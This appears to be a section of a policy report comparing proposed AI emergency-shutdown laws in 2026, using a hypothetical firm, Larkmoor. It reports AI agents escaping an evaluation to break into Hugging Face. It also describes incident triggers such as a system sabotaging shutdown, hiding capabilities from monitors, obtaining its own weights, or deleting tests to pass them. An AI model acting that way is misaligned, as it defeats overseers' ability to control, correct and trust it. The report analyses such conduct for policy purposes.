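Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the most detailed American proposal in late July 2026. In early September it was still in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
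- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Larkmoor loses about $60,000 in fees for each hour of a halt, which works out to roughly $525 million a year, so it would just pass the revenue test. A developer that only publishes its weights for others to download might not be covered. However, the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available.

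Within 90 days, the Secretary would have to require these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, including throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving the work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This list resembles the one in *Deployment Corrections*, with a fallback added. But the Secretary would only have to consider these milder measures, so the final rule could omit them all. The government would have another 90 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, so companies might have to build the means before they saw the guidance.

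An emergency order would depend on a "covered incident", which is any of the following outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or other structured testing:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
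- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by subverting a monitor or obtaining its own weights

The last of these has no minimum level of harm. Suppose a programmer asks Larkmoor's agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. It has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, and an official could in principle treat this as a reason to halt it.

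The Secretary could give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A strong suspicion that one was about to occur would not be enough. The Secretary could still act early, because a system might hide from a monitor or resist shutdown well before it did any damage.

The bill would require an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but not to the harm from the halt. It mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure in the part about what companies must be able to do, but not in the part about emergency orders. A Secretary could therefore order Larkmoor to stop everywhere without estimating what would happen at its twenty hospitals. To correct this, the bill could require the Secretary to compare the harm from the incident with the harm from the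 halt before giving an order, or within hours afterward if the order could not wait.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to keep the system off in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as refused. At the rates in Larkmoor's ledger, a full halt lasting those seven days would cost about $135 million. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

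Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The larger penalty is about 14 times what Larkmoor earns in a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day, so it might lose less by paying a few days of penalties than by obeying. The government could impose a penalty only after a hearing. For a quicker result, it would have to ask a court to enforce the order.

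### Two narrower proposals in Congress

The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would leave the decision to halt with companies. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, promoted it by saying that agents are "running loose in our networks" and that nobody can identify who built them. According to ITPro, the bill appeared on 15 September 2026 and would have NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. NIST and two other agencies published voluntary practices for developers in October, so part of this work has begun without the Act.

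Two bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced the other in the House on 24 September, saying that people must stay in control of complex AI systems. The name suggests that Kean's bill is closer to Lieu's than to Gottheimer's, but ITPro's account doesn't specify who could press the button or on what evidence, and whether such a law works would depend on those details.

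The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law and has just won a seat in Congress, has promised to propose federal legislation.

### California's recommendations

California considered compulsory kill switches before Congress did. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build them. The following year he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but doesn't give anyone the power to order a shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he changed course in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

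The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. It would require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut down a model. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report, developers would prepare procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This goes further than Lieu's bill, which would require developers to be able to shut down a model but would not require regular tests.

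Those specialists' independence is a weak point. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. According to CalMatters, the report therefore suggests that officials, not companies, might assign auditors to each evaluation. The state would also license the auditors and could revoke their licences.

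Under California's proposal, the developer would remain responsible for containing a fault. State officials could order a halt only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control, and only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

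The table compares this with Lieu's bill and the Commission's existing power.

| | Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2 August 2026 | Bill in the House | Not binding |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Grounds | Broken rules or a serious risk across the EU | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, which the developer cannot or will not contain |
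| Limit on the measure | Necessary and appropriate | Proportionate to the incident | Least restrictive that works |
| While the company appeals | Stays in force unless a court suspends it | Stays in force during a petition to the Secretary | Stays in force unless a court suspends it |
| End of the order | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | When the imminent danger passes |

California's version best fits this report's approach because officials would have to start with a partial halt if one was enough. Lieu's bill does more to verify that a company has obeyed.

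Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation to enact the recommendations and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature was not due back until 7 December, which leaves about two weeks. The proposal could survive a missed deadline, because his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

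### Whether any of them would have stopped the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, after warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. To prevent the break-in with a shutdown order, officials would have needed to learn of those signs, have grounds to act on them, and issue the order before 11 July.

The Commission could not have done this, because its power did not begin until 2 August. If the same attack happened today, it would be unclear whether the Act covers an internal model. A withdrawal would help little anyway, because it takes a model away from customers, and these agents were running inside OpenAI's own research environment.

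The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied either, because the bill excludes structured testing and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could have argued that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could have replied that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. It might also have argued that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The exclusion makes sense for harmless experiments, but *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments. Congress could amend the bill so that the exclusion ends as soon as a system acts outside the test.

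If the bill had applied, the deadline for a report would have depended on which warning counted as an incident. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A report on the agents' behaviour in late May would have been due in mid-June, before the break-in. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. If OpenAI had counted only from 20 July, when it learned of its part in the attack, the report would have been due on 4 August.

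California's recommendations would shorten this period to 48 hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. They would also require companies to report more kinds of incidents. Under the recommendations, OpenAI would have had to report the 27 June alert by 29 June and its 5 July findings by 7 July, if the new definition covered them.

But the state would probably not have had grounds for an order. On 7 July OpenAI could have shown officials a rebuilt server and a blocked route, which would have suggested that it was able and willing to contain the problem. Containment failed once the agents reached the internet again, but neither OpenAI nor the state knew that. By the time OpenAI found out, it was already stopping the agents itself.

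The Stop Rogue AI Act would not have let anyone order a halt, though a good standard might have required the staff on duty on 27 June to stop the test. An official who had read the report could have come closest to a useful intervention by calling on 7 July to ask what the agents had been using the server for. OpenAI's managers did not know, and trying to find out might have delayed the restart. In this incident, quick reporting to someone able to understand the report would have helped more than the power to order a shutdown.

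### The case for a government power

Supporters' best argument is that customers and the public bear most of the risk. A company that counts only its own costs, as Larkmoor might when it sets its threshold, can therefore keep running an agent that it should stop. An outside authority that didn't depend on the fees could order the halt that the company had a reason to postpone.

Lieu adds that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, so the government needs a clear process for stopping it before it does catastrophic harm. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold an emergency power for unforeseen threats that existing standards do not cover, subject to prompt court review. It argues that if companies define safety for themselves, there are no standards. Strong measures also have public support. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*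 (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should pause.

The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. At Hugging Face, OpenAI misunderstood the danger, and there is no sign that it recognised it and kept going for the money. It later paused its most advanced training twice without an order, though those pauses mostly affected research. The clearest conflict over a product was about Fable 5, which Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw, according to a White House adviser. That dispute shows that a company may refuse, but it does not show that the government was right to insist, because the two sides still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

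Another argument for legislation should appeal to people who distrust the government. Officials have already shown that they can stop a model without a law designed for it. Tech Policy Press complains that the White House has been assessing new models without published criteria or fixed deadlines, and now intends to keep its framework secret. A statute with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would at least give companies rules to hold officials to. It would also have to limit the use of older powers, or officials who could not meet its conditions could go back to export controls.

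### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that officials are far more likely to misuse it or create unforeseen problems. The Hugging Face dates support his point about speed.

His worry about misuse is hardest to dismiss when the trigger for a shutdown is vague. A government that disliked what a model told people about an election could search the model's records for an unintended goal, and under Lieu's bill it would probably find something. The company would first have to appeal to the official who ordered the shutdown. Companies' confidential submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might struggle to judge the evidence. Thierer thinks any government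 power to switch off a communications technology endangers free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of this concern and partly because the switch might have created a single point of failure.

Attackers raise the same concern, because someone who could forge a government order, or corrupt the official who signs it, might shut down several AI companies in an afternoon. Government orders would therefore need at least as much protection as Larkmoor gives its own stop commands.

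Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. A company could satisfy Lieu's bill with a working shutdown command and never find out whether its customers' fallbacks work. California's independent tests would make this less likely if they also covered what happens to customers. Some evidence suggests that leaving the matter to companies has not worked well either. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent Kiteworks had forecast.

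A kill switch could also fail to reach many AI systems. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point notes that AI runs on phones, laptops and many different networks, and that someone would have to find it all before shutting it down. Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. These problems limit what an order can achieve, but a government may still want to stop the largest models, which mostly run in a few companies' data centres.

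The economic argument is less certain. Reason compares AI with commercial drones, arguing that years of American paperwork held the drone industry back while China came to dominate the market. But drone companies needed approval before they could fly, while a company under Lieu's bill could run its model freely until it received a shutdown order. The bill's main economic cost would come from false halts and customers' fear of them. Barlet, who warned of harm from switches without clear standards, also told ITPro that clear requirements can make organisations more willing to invest in AI. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

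The bill's text is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and a week before OpenAI discovered its own part in it. Reason's description of the bill as a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident" is therefore probably unfair to its drafters, though the incident may have affected when Lieu introduced it.

### Court approval before or after the halt

The two sides disagree more about who may order a shutdown than about the means to stop a system. Reason accepts that companies may sometimes have to shut down their own systems. Barlet wants clear standards for using a switch, and supporters of a government shutdown power, such as ARI, want courts to check it. Anthropic lost Fable 5 to a government order in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that the company nonetheless wants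 California to be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk.

Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would have to convince a judge before the model stopped, whereas under California's recommendations, the model would stop first and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. Going to court first protects companies and their customers from a mistaken or malicious order, but a fault like the one at Knight Capital would be over before a judge had read the papers. Stopping the model first is faster, but a mistaken halt would harm customers until the court acted.

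A time limit could combine the two. Officials could order a halt of up to 72 hours, which would lapse unless a judge extended it. For Larkmoor, a full three-day halt would cost about $58 million, compared with $135 million for the seven days that a petition could take under Lieu's bill. Even $58 million would be justified only to avert a very large loss. If $1 billion were at stake, the chance of danger would have to be at least 5.8 percent. Officials should therefore first ask whether a cheaper order would be enough, such as one disabling the agent's power to release payments.

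Someone would still have to decide when the agent could run again. Lieu's bill contains no rule for ending an order, so Larkmoor might repair the fault, pass every test in its own restart plan and still have no right to a decision. California would require officials to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, but a danger can pass simply because the system is off. An order should specify the evidence required to lift it, and the official who signs it should be required to review that evidence within a fixed number of days.
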